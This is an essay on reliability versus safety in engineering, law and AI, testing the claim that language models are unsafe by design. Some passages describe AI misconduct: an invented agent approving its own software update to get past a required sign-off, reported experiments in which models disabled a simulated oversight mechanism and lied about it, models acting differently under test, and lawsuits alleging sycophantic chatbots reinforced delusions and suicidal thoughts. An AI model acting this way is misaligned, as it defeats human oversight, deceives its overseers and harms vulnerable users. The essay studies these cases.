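# What it means to call a class of AI systems unsafe by design rather than unreliable

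## Reliability and safety: two different properties

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to be helpful. Chatbots, coding assistants and many automated office tools run on such models. Nobody disputes that they make mistakes. Some critics go further and call language models unsafe by design, meaning that features their makers intended make them hazardous even when they work as built. These critics apply the charge to the whole class, including better versions of the same kind of product. Whether the critics are right depends in part on the distinction between reliability and safety, which safety engineers drew long before anyone built a language model.

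### Reliability, hazard, risk and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification requires, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Engineers usually express it as a probability. In a simple model, every working device in a large batch of identical devices has the same small chance of failing in the next hour, however old it is. If λ is this constant failure rate and R(t) is the share of the batch still working after time t, then the batch loses a fraction λdt of its working devices over a short interval dt. So dR/dt = −λR, and because every device works at the start, R(t) = e^(−λt). If λ is one failure per thousand hours, about 90% of the devices last a hundred hours and about 37% last a thousand hours, the mean time between failures (1/λ). Real parts wear out, so the constant rate is a simplification. More importantly, R(t) depends only on how often devices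 fail, so a lift door that sticks counts the same as a lift cable that snaps.

Failure is also relative to a specification. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes did not fail, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. She adds that where nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, no behaviour can count as a failure. According to the textbook chapter *Safety*, machine-learned models, such as language models, have no meaningful functional specification, and engineers may be unable to say what correctness would mean. A reliability figure for a model therefore applies only to a particular task with an agreed standard of success, not to the model in general.

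A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under conditions likely to occur. The same chapter gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot is in a hazardous state even if the pavement is empty and no accident follows. Leveson's own definition counts more states as hazards because it assumes worst-case conditions instead of likely ones. Dobbe (2022) applies this definition to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. Dobbe considers the concept practical because it helps designers focus on states that the system should never enter, which they can often design out.

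Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, most simply by multiplying the two. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system meets its specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe once its risk falls below a tolerable level, which depends on the setting. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers. On this view, no system is perfectly safe, and anyone who calls a system unsafe should say how much risk would have been tolerable.

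### Leveson's thesis

Leveson's thesis is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Her best-known evidence that it is not sufficient is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, as was normal for the legs. But under the requirements the software engineers had been given, such a signal indicated touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* gives the spacecraft's altitude at that moment as about 130 feet and its impact speed as about 50 miles per hour. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

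The lander sent back no data during the landing, so this account is an inference. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* called the spurious signals the most probable cause, based on extensive tests. The newspaper also called the fault a software flaw, while Leveson holds that the software performed correctly. The two descriptions are compatible if the flaw lay in the requirements. Either way, the lander would still have crashed if the software had followed the same requirements more reliably.

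Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. The plant's programmers had been told that, if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, just after catalyst had entered the reactor and the computer had begun to increase the flow of cooling water, a sensor correctly reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and a relief valve released the contents into the air. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Opening the water valve before the catalyst valve would have prevented the accident.

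Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even when the whole system, and not just each of its parts, is reliable. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

Fail-safe design shows most clearly that a system can be safe without being reliable. In a common type of railway signalling, an electric current runs through the rails and holds a relay in the position that permits a green light. The wheels of a train divert the current, the relay drops, and the signal turns red. A flat battery or a broken wire also cuts the current and turns the signal red. These faults delay trains, but they do not themselves cause collisions. People can also be unreliable yet safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes operators who prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure, and cites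 the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators followed theirs.

All four combinations of reliable or unreliable parts with a safe or unsafe system have occurred:

| | System safe | System unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts reliable** | Commercial jets: at the 2022 rate, someone flying daily would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident (National Academies) | Mars Polar Lander: legs and software met their requirements, and the spacecraft crashed |
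| **Parts unreliable** | Railway signal that fails to red: trains stop and wait | Atlas F missiles: few launches succeeded, and four of 71 blew up in their silos within 18 months (Leveson) |

Manufacturers of commercial aircraft pursue safety largely through reliability, by setting a maximum failure rate for each component. In her white paper, Leveson grants that this method has succeeded, partly because aircraft designs change slowly enough for engineers to learn from each accident. That success is consistent with her thesis, which is only that neither property guarantees or requires the other. The thesis does not establish how often systems in a given industry have one property without the other, though this is probably more common where designs are new.

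Making a system more reliable can sometimes make it less safe. In Leveson's example, thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion does more damage. *Safety* proposes adding a valve that lets gas escape before the pressure becomes dangerous. A thin-walled tank with this valve can be safer than a thick-walled tank without one.

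A perfectly reliable system would be safe if its specification ruled out every hazard, but the people who write a specification can forbid only the hazards they have thought of. At the English reactor, nobody had thought of a gearbox alarm arriving just after the catalyst was added. Carmakers already work with a standard for this kind of danger, ISO 21448, which covers risks that arise when an automated system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or is misused in a way its designers could have foreseen. Critics of language models are thus using an ordinary engineering idea when they say that a product can be dangerous while working as built.

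### When errors become dangerous

Suppose, to take an invented example, that two companies each let an agent pay their bills. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. Agent A fails at 5% of its tasks, and each failure costs $20 to put right. Agent B fails at only 0.01%, but each failure sends $1,000,000 to a stranger who keeps it. The expected loss per task is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure:

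- Agent A: 0.05 × $20 = $1
- Agent B: 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100

Agent B fails 500 times less often than Agent A, but its expected loss is 100 times higher. Its developer would have to cut the failure rate to one in a million to bring the expected loss down to $1. The company could achieve the same reduction in expected loss without changing the agent if its bank refused every payment above $10,000. Agent B's danger is also harder to notice. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, Agent A would fail about fifty times, while Agent B would have about a 90% chance of not failing once (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905).

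A trial without failures encourages trust, and trust is one way unreliability becomes dangerous, because a wrong answer does harm only if someone uses it. In *The valley of medium reliability*, Cook argues that people prepare for systems that fail often, but get hurt by systems that fail just rarely enough to make them careless. He recalls that drivers treated early satellite navigation as a source of suggestions, then began to follow it blindly once it had improved a little. Cook offers anecdotes and no measurements, but investigators have documented the pattern in at least one death. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation.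 The system arguably did not fail by the standard of its specification, but the driver was relying on it to do something it was not built to do.

The other way is to give the system power to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, lists three features of a deployment that affect how bad a loss of human control could be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The same features determine how much harm ordinary errors do. A customer-service chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer, but an agent with access to a company's servers may delete them. This is why many engineers regard safety as a property of the deployed system rather than of the model inside it.

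### How developers make a language model

Developers collect an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. They split it into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the output with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Grammar, facts and styles of argument all help with prediction, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each, though no programmer has entered them as rules. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but what it writes may be false.

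Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to change how it tends to respond. They may train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward may depend on which of several answers people preferred or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the result passes an automatic check. Finally, developers can turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, a memory, a means of running code, and software that lets it work through a task step by step. Each stage of training favours something slightly different. The initial training favours likely text, training on human preferences favours answers that people approve of, and training with automatic checks favours results that pass. These outputs are often true and what the user wanted, but the training does not guarantee either.

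### Wrong answers and unwanted successes

If a lawyer asks a model for precedents and it cites a case that the named court never decided, with believable parties, a real court and a year, this is a reliability failure. The lawyer asked for real cases and the model did not supply one, and a more accurate model or a check against a legal database would fix the problem. The amount of harm depends on whether the lawyer files the citation without checking it.

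Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a software update running by the evening, but a colleague has not yet given the required approval. The agent's account can grant approvals, so the agent approves the update itself and installs it, and the update works. This would count as a success on a test that scores finished tasks. A more capable agent would not obviously be an improvement, since it might find such workarounds more often. If the agent's training has left it disposed to treat approvals as obstacles, it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developer or user intended.

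There is laboratory evidence for this second kind of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Given that instruction, however, it is debatable how far the models exceeded their orders.

The same report covers reliability and loss of control in separate sections, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The reliability section covers fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, which no combination of current methods eliminates. The section on loss of control covers whether a system has the ability and propensity to undermine human oversight, and whether its environment gives it the opportunity.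 The report classes both kinds of problem as malfunctions, a word that fits the invented citation better than the agent that approved its own update. The two also overlap, because agents leave people less time to step in before an ordinary error does harm.

A system can become more reliable without becoming safer. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for the report, notes that fabricated answers have become less common, but that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes safety testing harder. Unreliability can even offer some protection. The report, published in February 2026, argued that AI systems could not yet escape human control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not recover from surprises, although the length of task they could manage was growing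 quickly. Greater reliability on long tasks would remove that obstacle, whatever aim the agents were pursuing.

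## What a claim about a whole class of systems must show

Examining a product can show that it is dangerous, but showing that every product of its kind is dangerous takes a reason that also applies to products nobody has examined or built yet. "Language models are unsafe by design" is a claim about a whole kind, and two people who both accept it may believe quite different things.

### Which systems, and how strong a claim

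Critics may mean any of four classes, and a hazard that follows from the defining feature of one class may not arise in another.

| Class | Defining feature | A hazard that might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictors | Developers train them to continue text | Likely but false statements |
| Fine-tuned chat models | Developers train them further on answers that people prefer | Agreement with a user's mistakes or delusions |
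| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | Training strengthens whatever earned a reward | Workarounds that pass a check but break a rule |
| Deep networks above human ability | Nobody wrote the rules they follow, and they outperform people | Harmful plans that people cannot detect or stop |

A coding agent is usually a next-token predictor, a chat model and a reward-trained agent at once. A chess program can beat every human player without predicting any text, so anyone who objects to all networks above human ability has to say which abilities count. Evidence against one class may also be irrelevant to another. If chat models flatter users because people preferred flattering answers during training, their flattery is not evidence against a base model that had no preference training.

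A critic who calls language models unsafe by design may mean that every model built so far is unsafe, that every model current methods can produce would be unsafe, or that no possible language model could be safe. Tests can in principle settle the claim about existing models. The claim about current methods requires a reason to think the methods themselves produce the hazard, and one safe model made by those methods would refute it. The claim about every possible model requires something close to a proof. Observed failures directly support only the claim about existing models, but anyone who advises developers to abandon the approach has to establish at least the claim about current methods.

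How much risk is tolerable depends on the setting, so the claim must also say what the system is used for and what alternative it is compared with. A complete claim might be: "Every agent that developers can train with current reinforcement-learning methods will lose more money than the clerks it replaces if it controls a company's payments without supervision." Companies could test this claim, which may well be false.

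### Five demands on the evidence

A claim that a whole class of systems is unsafe by design must identify a mechanism through which the defining features of the class lead to the hazard. Without one, a list of accidents shows only that some members of the class have gone wrong. Suppose a critic says that chat models encourage delusions because developers reward answers that users like. Models trained without that reward should then show less of the behaviour. If they show just as much, the critic has picked the wrong mechanism or the wrong class.

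The hazard should also turn up in systems from independent makers. Suppose any one company has an even chance of introducing a certain fault through its own choices, such as careless data selection. If five companies that share nothing all sell systems with the fault, the chance of this happening through their separate choices alone is 0.5^5, or 1 in 32, so a common cause becomes more plausible. If four of them copied the fifth, the chance is 1 in 2, and the five cases are little more evidence than one. Real AI developers fall between these extremes because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and train on much the same text. A fault in all their models may therefore come from shared habits rather than from anything inherent in language models.

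A hazard resists repair if it remains after serious attempts to remove it without also removing the features that define the class or make the product useful. If nobody has tried hard to repair it, the lack of a repair proves little. A partial repair can be just as hard to interpret, because the remaining risk may still be intolerable.

Critics must also show serious harm in realistic use. Researchers who set out to make a system fail can often do so, and the result matters more if ordinary users will meet the same conditions or attackers have reason to create them. Harms that have never happened, such as a permanent loss of human control, have no accident counts, so critics who fear them have to rely on experiments and on the mechanism, which must then be especially well supported.

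Critics must also compare the systems with a person or a simpler program doing the same job, or with not doing the job at all. Those who propose a different kind of AI as a replacement need evidence that it would be safer.

Weaker claims need less evidence. Someone who says that today's chatbots are too risky for children does not have to prove that no developer could ever fix them. Critics and developers disagree about who should supply the evidence, and a government may reasonably restrict a product before anyone has met all five demands.

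### Changing the class after a counterexample

Anyone who makes a claim about a whole class of systems must define the class before seeing the results. Suppose a critic says that no language model can withstand attempts to extract dangerous instructions. A developer then combines a model with a separate filter, and the combination withstands every attack for a year. The critic replies that a model with a filter is not really a language model. That reply is fair if the critic said beforehand that the claim covered only models without filters. But if the critic excludes filtered models only after seeing the result, and would make another exclusion after the next success, "language model" has come to mean "model that fails". No result could then count against the claim, and it would no longer help anyone decide which systems to avoid.

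Developers can do the same in reverse by blaming each failure on a version they have already replaced. Both sides can avoid this by defining the class in advance, using features people can check without knowing whether the system is safe, such as its architecture, training and tools.

### The reactors at Chernobyl

The RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, uses graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. Slow neutrons sustain the chain reaction, and the water absorbs some of them. When water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction can speed up and make more heat and steam. Engineers say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles.

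The rods meant to stop the reaction also had a fault. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When operators pulled a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started back in, the graphite pushed out the water below, which had been absorbing neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

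Soviet experts at first blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found their account plausible. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the advisers shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and named the control rods and the positive feedback as its two crucial defects. They still criticised the operators, and they warned that nobody may ever know whether the rods triggered the accident. In their view, the case against the design did not depend on the answer, because the rods could have done so.

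This is a strong example of a hazard with a known mechanism and terrible consequences. Planners also compared the RBMK with alternatives, though not specifically on safety. According to a Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted, they considered three types of reactor for the site and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it because its equipment was easier to get.

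The evidence from independent makers is weaker. The commission found that nobody had redeveloped the original RBMK design for the later plants. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactors combine graphite with water cooling. We therefore can't tell from the RBMK's record how much of the danger came from that combination and how much came from the mistakes of one group of designers.

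A sweeping claim about the RBMK fails because engineers could repair the reactor's faults. Engineers discovered the rod fault in 1983 at another RBMK plant, Ignalina. The chief engineering organisation told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did. After the accident, Soviet authorities told the IAEA that engineers had replaced the rods, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds and installed a faster emergency system. The authorities said engineers had also added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and begun using more highly enriched fuel, which made the void coefficient less positive. The IAEA's advisers were reporting what they had been told, and they warned that operators would lose the benefit of the new fuel if they left it in the reactor for longer than before.

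The modified reactors still used graphite and boiling water. Even before the accident, the void coefficient was negative when the fuel was fresh, and it became positive partly because the designers let operators remove absorbers as the fuel burned. The RBMK was unsafe by design, but it could be fixed. The three years between the discovery at Ignalina and the accident are evidence of neglect, not an unfixable fault. Likewise, a fault may persist through several generations of language models because developers had other priorities.

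### The Corvair

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused General Motors of selling a dangerously designed car, the Chevrolet Corvair. The engine was in the rear, and in the 1960 to 1963 models the rear wheels hung on swinging half-axles, so the outer wheel could tuck under the car in a hard turn. In 1970 he wrote to the US Secretary of Transportation that these models were "uniquely unstable" and that company tests had shown them rolling over at under 30 miles per hour.

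The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, then tested a 1963 Corvair against a Ford Falcon, a Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault of similar age, as well as a 1967 Corvair. A machine steered the cars so that differences between drivers would not affect the results. Supports on each side kept the cars from overturning, and the engineers counted a support touching the ground as a rollover. By this measure, the Volkswagen and the Renault rolled over in some tests, but the 1963 Corvair, the Falcon and the Valiant never did. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the early Corvair handled at least as well as some contemporary cars.

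The agency also asked whether ordinary drivers would meet the conditions that critics feared. In a gentle turn, the early Corvair tended to run wide, like most cars. At a sideways acceleration between 0.4 and 0.5 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), it began to turn more sharply than the driver had steered. General Motors' research suggested that drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle do not attempt turns above about 0.3 g. That figure came from the accused company, but an independent study of 10,290 turns in normal driving found that sideways acceleration peaked at 0.26 g.

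The tests had serious limits. The agency ran them all on dry road with good grip, and it admitted that nobody had checked them against real driving. Accident records were scarce. One study found a higher share of rollovers for the Corvair than for other light cars, while another found a slightly lower share. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* disputes the common belief that the agency cleared the car.

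The tests are evidence against Nader's charge that the Corvair was uniquely unstable, but they don't show that small rear-engined cars with swinging half-axles were safe, since the Volkswagen shared that layout and did worse. Nader had already argued in a second letter that the Volkswagen's tendency to roll over would not excuse the Corvair's. The 1967 Corvair, which had a redesigned rear suspension, could turn at 0.7 g before its driver lost control, compared with 0.6 g for the early model. The 1967 car is a counterexample to the claim that all Corvairs were unstable, but it does not refute a claim about the old suspension and may even support it. Anyone testing a claim about a class should say in advance whether the class is defined by a brand or a mechanism.

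### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a much broader claim in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system that is both, he argued, small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Adding safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

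Perrow also compared risks with benefits and alternatives. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping and improving chemical plants and air travel.

In response, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, where people did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, spare staff and equipment, attention to small errors, and letting whoever knew most make urgent decisions, regardless of rank. If they were right, good organisation can keep a complex and tightly coupled system safe.

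These cases count against Perrow only if the systems were complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and her co-authors argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft well apart. A good record can also be partly the result of luck. The American military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined its control of nuclear weapons and found a series of alarming near misses.

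Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, with no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, which weakens his claim. A supporter can explain a safe system by calling it loosely coupled or saying its accident has not happened yet. The prediction that a system "will have an accident" gives no rate or time limit, so it is compatible with any safety record so far. Perrow's mechanism still helps people spot danger. It applies to language models mainly when companies connect them to other systems that act quickly and affect one another, and it would apply to many other programs connected in the same way.

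### Design defects in American law

American product law also separates a faulty item from a faulty design. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of case-law principles by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Section 2 distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

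A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, while a line of bottles made with too-thin glass has a design defect. Manufacturing defects rarely matter for language models, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If one copy gives a harmful answer, the others could usually have given it too.

Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who drafted section 2, distinguish two questions a court could ask about a design: whether the maker could have sold a safer version of the same kind of product at an acceptable cost, and whether the risks of the whole kind outweigh its usefulness. In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009), they want courts to consider only the first. Removing the alcohol from whisky, for example, would make it safer but destroy what nearly all its drinkers want. They argue that legislatures should decide whether such products may be sold at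 all.

Twerski and Henderson found that plaintiffs whose products had worked as intended rarely, if ever, reached a jury without evidence of an alternative design. They were assessing the success of their own rule, and others object to it. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in an open casebook, traces part of the controversy to the way section 2 appears to require an alternative design instead of treating it as one way to prove a defect.

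In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey made it possible to condemn a whole category of products. A 23-year-old man had dived into an above-ground pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he struck his head. His expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex used in in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool lined with any other material than vinyl. The manufacturer's expert replied that a slippery bottom protects divers because their outstretched arms glide along it.

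The trial judge let the jury consider only whether the warning was adequate. The supreme court held that the jury should also have considered whether the pool's dangers outweighed its usefulness, even if no safer alternative existed. It sent the case back for a new trial without finding the pool defective.

New Jersey's legislature later made such claims harder to win. Makers now have what the New Jersey Courts call an absolute defence if no practical and feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The statute makes an exception for egregiously unsafe products, but only if they have little or no usefulness. A case against language models as a class would probably fail on that condition alone.

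Maryland's highest court went further in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), holding that makers of cheap, easily hidden handguns could be liable to people whom criminals shot with them, even though it did not call the guns defective. The legislature overrode the decision in 1988. Twerski and Henderson say that American courts have never held makers liable for a whole category of products. That claim is defensible only if it excludes rulings like Maryland's, which did not rest on a defect. The Restatement's comments allow courts to condemn a very dangerous product of minimal social value, but Twerski and Henderson found no court that had used this exception in its first ten years. Iowa's supreme court refused to apply it to a trampoline.

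Where courts require an alternative design, an injured person usually wins by showing that the maker could have made the product safer. A critic who makes the stronger claim that no language model can be made safe gives up that argument. Pointing to a different kind of AI would help only if the court accepted it as another version of the same product. In one New York case that Twerski and Henderson cite, the court refused to treat light cigarettes as a substitute for regular ones, because that would have condemned regular cigarettes as a category.

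### The chatbot cases

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. The parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were true.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling established. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* calls the question open. Both are partly right. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not claims about the ideas expressed in it. But she was deciding only whether the case could continue, and no higher court reviewed the point.

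In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued in San Francisco over ChatGPT. According to Mondaq, they allege among other things that the chatbot failed to disengage. The same court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame a "sycophantic design" intended to please and agree with users. National Law Review noted in May 2026 that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which could defeat the product claims if the court agrees. Courts had also not settled whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's output or how the usual tests for a design defect apply to language models.

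In May 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covered another mother's suit over ChatGPT's design. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI. The claims in all of these cases are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm.

The complaints about sycophancy come closest to a claim about a class, because many developers train chat models on human approval. But the plaintiffs mainly attack features that a developer could change. The alternative design could be a chatbot that flatters less and ends dangerous conversations, so the plaintiffs could win every case without showing that language models are unsafe as a class.

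### The European directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will soon give European claimants a clearer route to compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet as a service. The argument that ChatGPT is a service and not a product would therefore carry much less weight in Europe. Compensation can cover medically recognised harm to mental health as well as physical injury.

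Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use and any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. Claimants need not propose an alternative design, but they cannot prove a defect merely by pointing to a better product.

Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, though the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A claimant could therefore win without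 anyone identifying which feature of a language model caused the harm. Such a judgment would compensate the injured person but offer little support for a claim about the whole class, which needs evidence of the mechanism that the court presumed.

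## The claim that language models have no built-in constraints

Yann LeCun argues that every language model is unsafe because it writes one token after another, and nothing in its construction checks what it is about to do against a rule. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced his departure in November 2025, so he knows the technology well. He would also profit if the industry abandoned it, because he now chairs AMI Labs, a company building a different kind of AI.

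### Writing without looking ahead

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, the token's probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Software then picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an agent, some of the text consists of commands that other software carries out, and a command to delete a customer's records is generated in the same way as any other text.

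A chess program, by contrast, has a built-in routine that lists the legal moves, and it chooses only from that list, so it never moves a rook diagonally, however badly it plays. It also tries out moves and compares the resulting positions before it chooses one. LeCun complains that a language model has no equivalent of either step. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

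Developers use fine-tuning in place of rules. In a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and said that language models depend on fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning makes a refusal the most likely reply to a dangerous request by lowering the scores of unwanted tokens. But a token's probability is proportional to exp(z), where z is its score, and exp(z) is positive for any finite z, so the probability never reaches zero. LeCun holds that some prompt can always raise it again.

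LeCun's reason is that developers can train a model on only some of the infinitely many things people might type. He told Manyika that there is always a long tail of prompts outside the training set, and that models answer those with nonsense. This argument is about reliability. To extend it to safety, he must also assume that some of those prompts produce competent harmful answers instead of nonsense. Attackers have found many such prompts for existing models, but whether every possible model has them is a mathematical question. According to the show notes for a May 2026 interview, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he explains why he believes language models are "intrinsically unsafe". The phrase comes from the show notes and may not be his own.

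The architecture does allow some rules. Software can set a token's probability to zero before sampling, and developers do this when they need output in a fixed format. But harm rarely depends on a single token. The same payment command may settle a bill or empty an account, depending on who receives the money, so a rule against harmful payments requires a way to predict the payment's effect. LeCun's argument is strongest here. The systems he proposes would predict the results of a plan and reject plans that break fixed limits.

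LeCun's claim is weaker if he means that language models cannot predict consequences at all. A current model will usually give a sensible answer when asked what happens if someone deletes a company's only database. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind told LeCun that networks trained only to predict text develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. They may also develop some for cause and effect. A more defensible version of LeCun's claim is that nothing forces an agent to consult its predictions before it acts, or to stop when it predicts a bad outcome. Better prediction would not remove that hazard, because an agent can foresee harm and still cause it.

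### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's better-known argument is older and mathematical. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and no later token can bring the answer back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

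For long answers, the result depends heavily on e:

| Length of answer | e = 0.001 | e = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 90% |

This is the formula for a batch of devices with a constant failure rate, with tokens in place of hours. It therefore measures reliability and ignores how much harm an error does. It also misses harmful answers that contain no mistake. Accurate instructions for making a poison are in the set of correct answers, so a model with e = 0 would supply them without error.

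On the same slide as the formula, LeCun also states that language models "are not controllable" and cannot be made non-toxic, but neither claim follows from the formula. He could redefine e as the probability that a token makes the answer harmful, but he would then have to show that developers cannot make this probability small enough for a given use. He gives no measurement of e on the slide under either definition.

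### Whether the errors really accumulate

Dependence between errors does little on its own to undermine the formula, although critics often raise it as an objection. If e_t is the probability that token t spoils the answer, given that no earlier token has, then the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), whether or not the errors are related. The result depends on how large the e_t values are, and many are close to zero because the text so far leaves little choice about how to finish a word or close a bracket. If only 100 tokens in an answer of 10,000 carry a risk of 0.001 each, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

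The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker. Suppose each token also has a probability r of bringing a wrong answer back on course. The share p of answers on course settles when losses equal recoveries, so pe = (1 − p)r and p = r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, p settles at about 91%, however long the answer becomes. A model cannot erase a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try again. For most tasks, only the final result counts.

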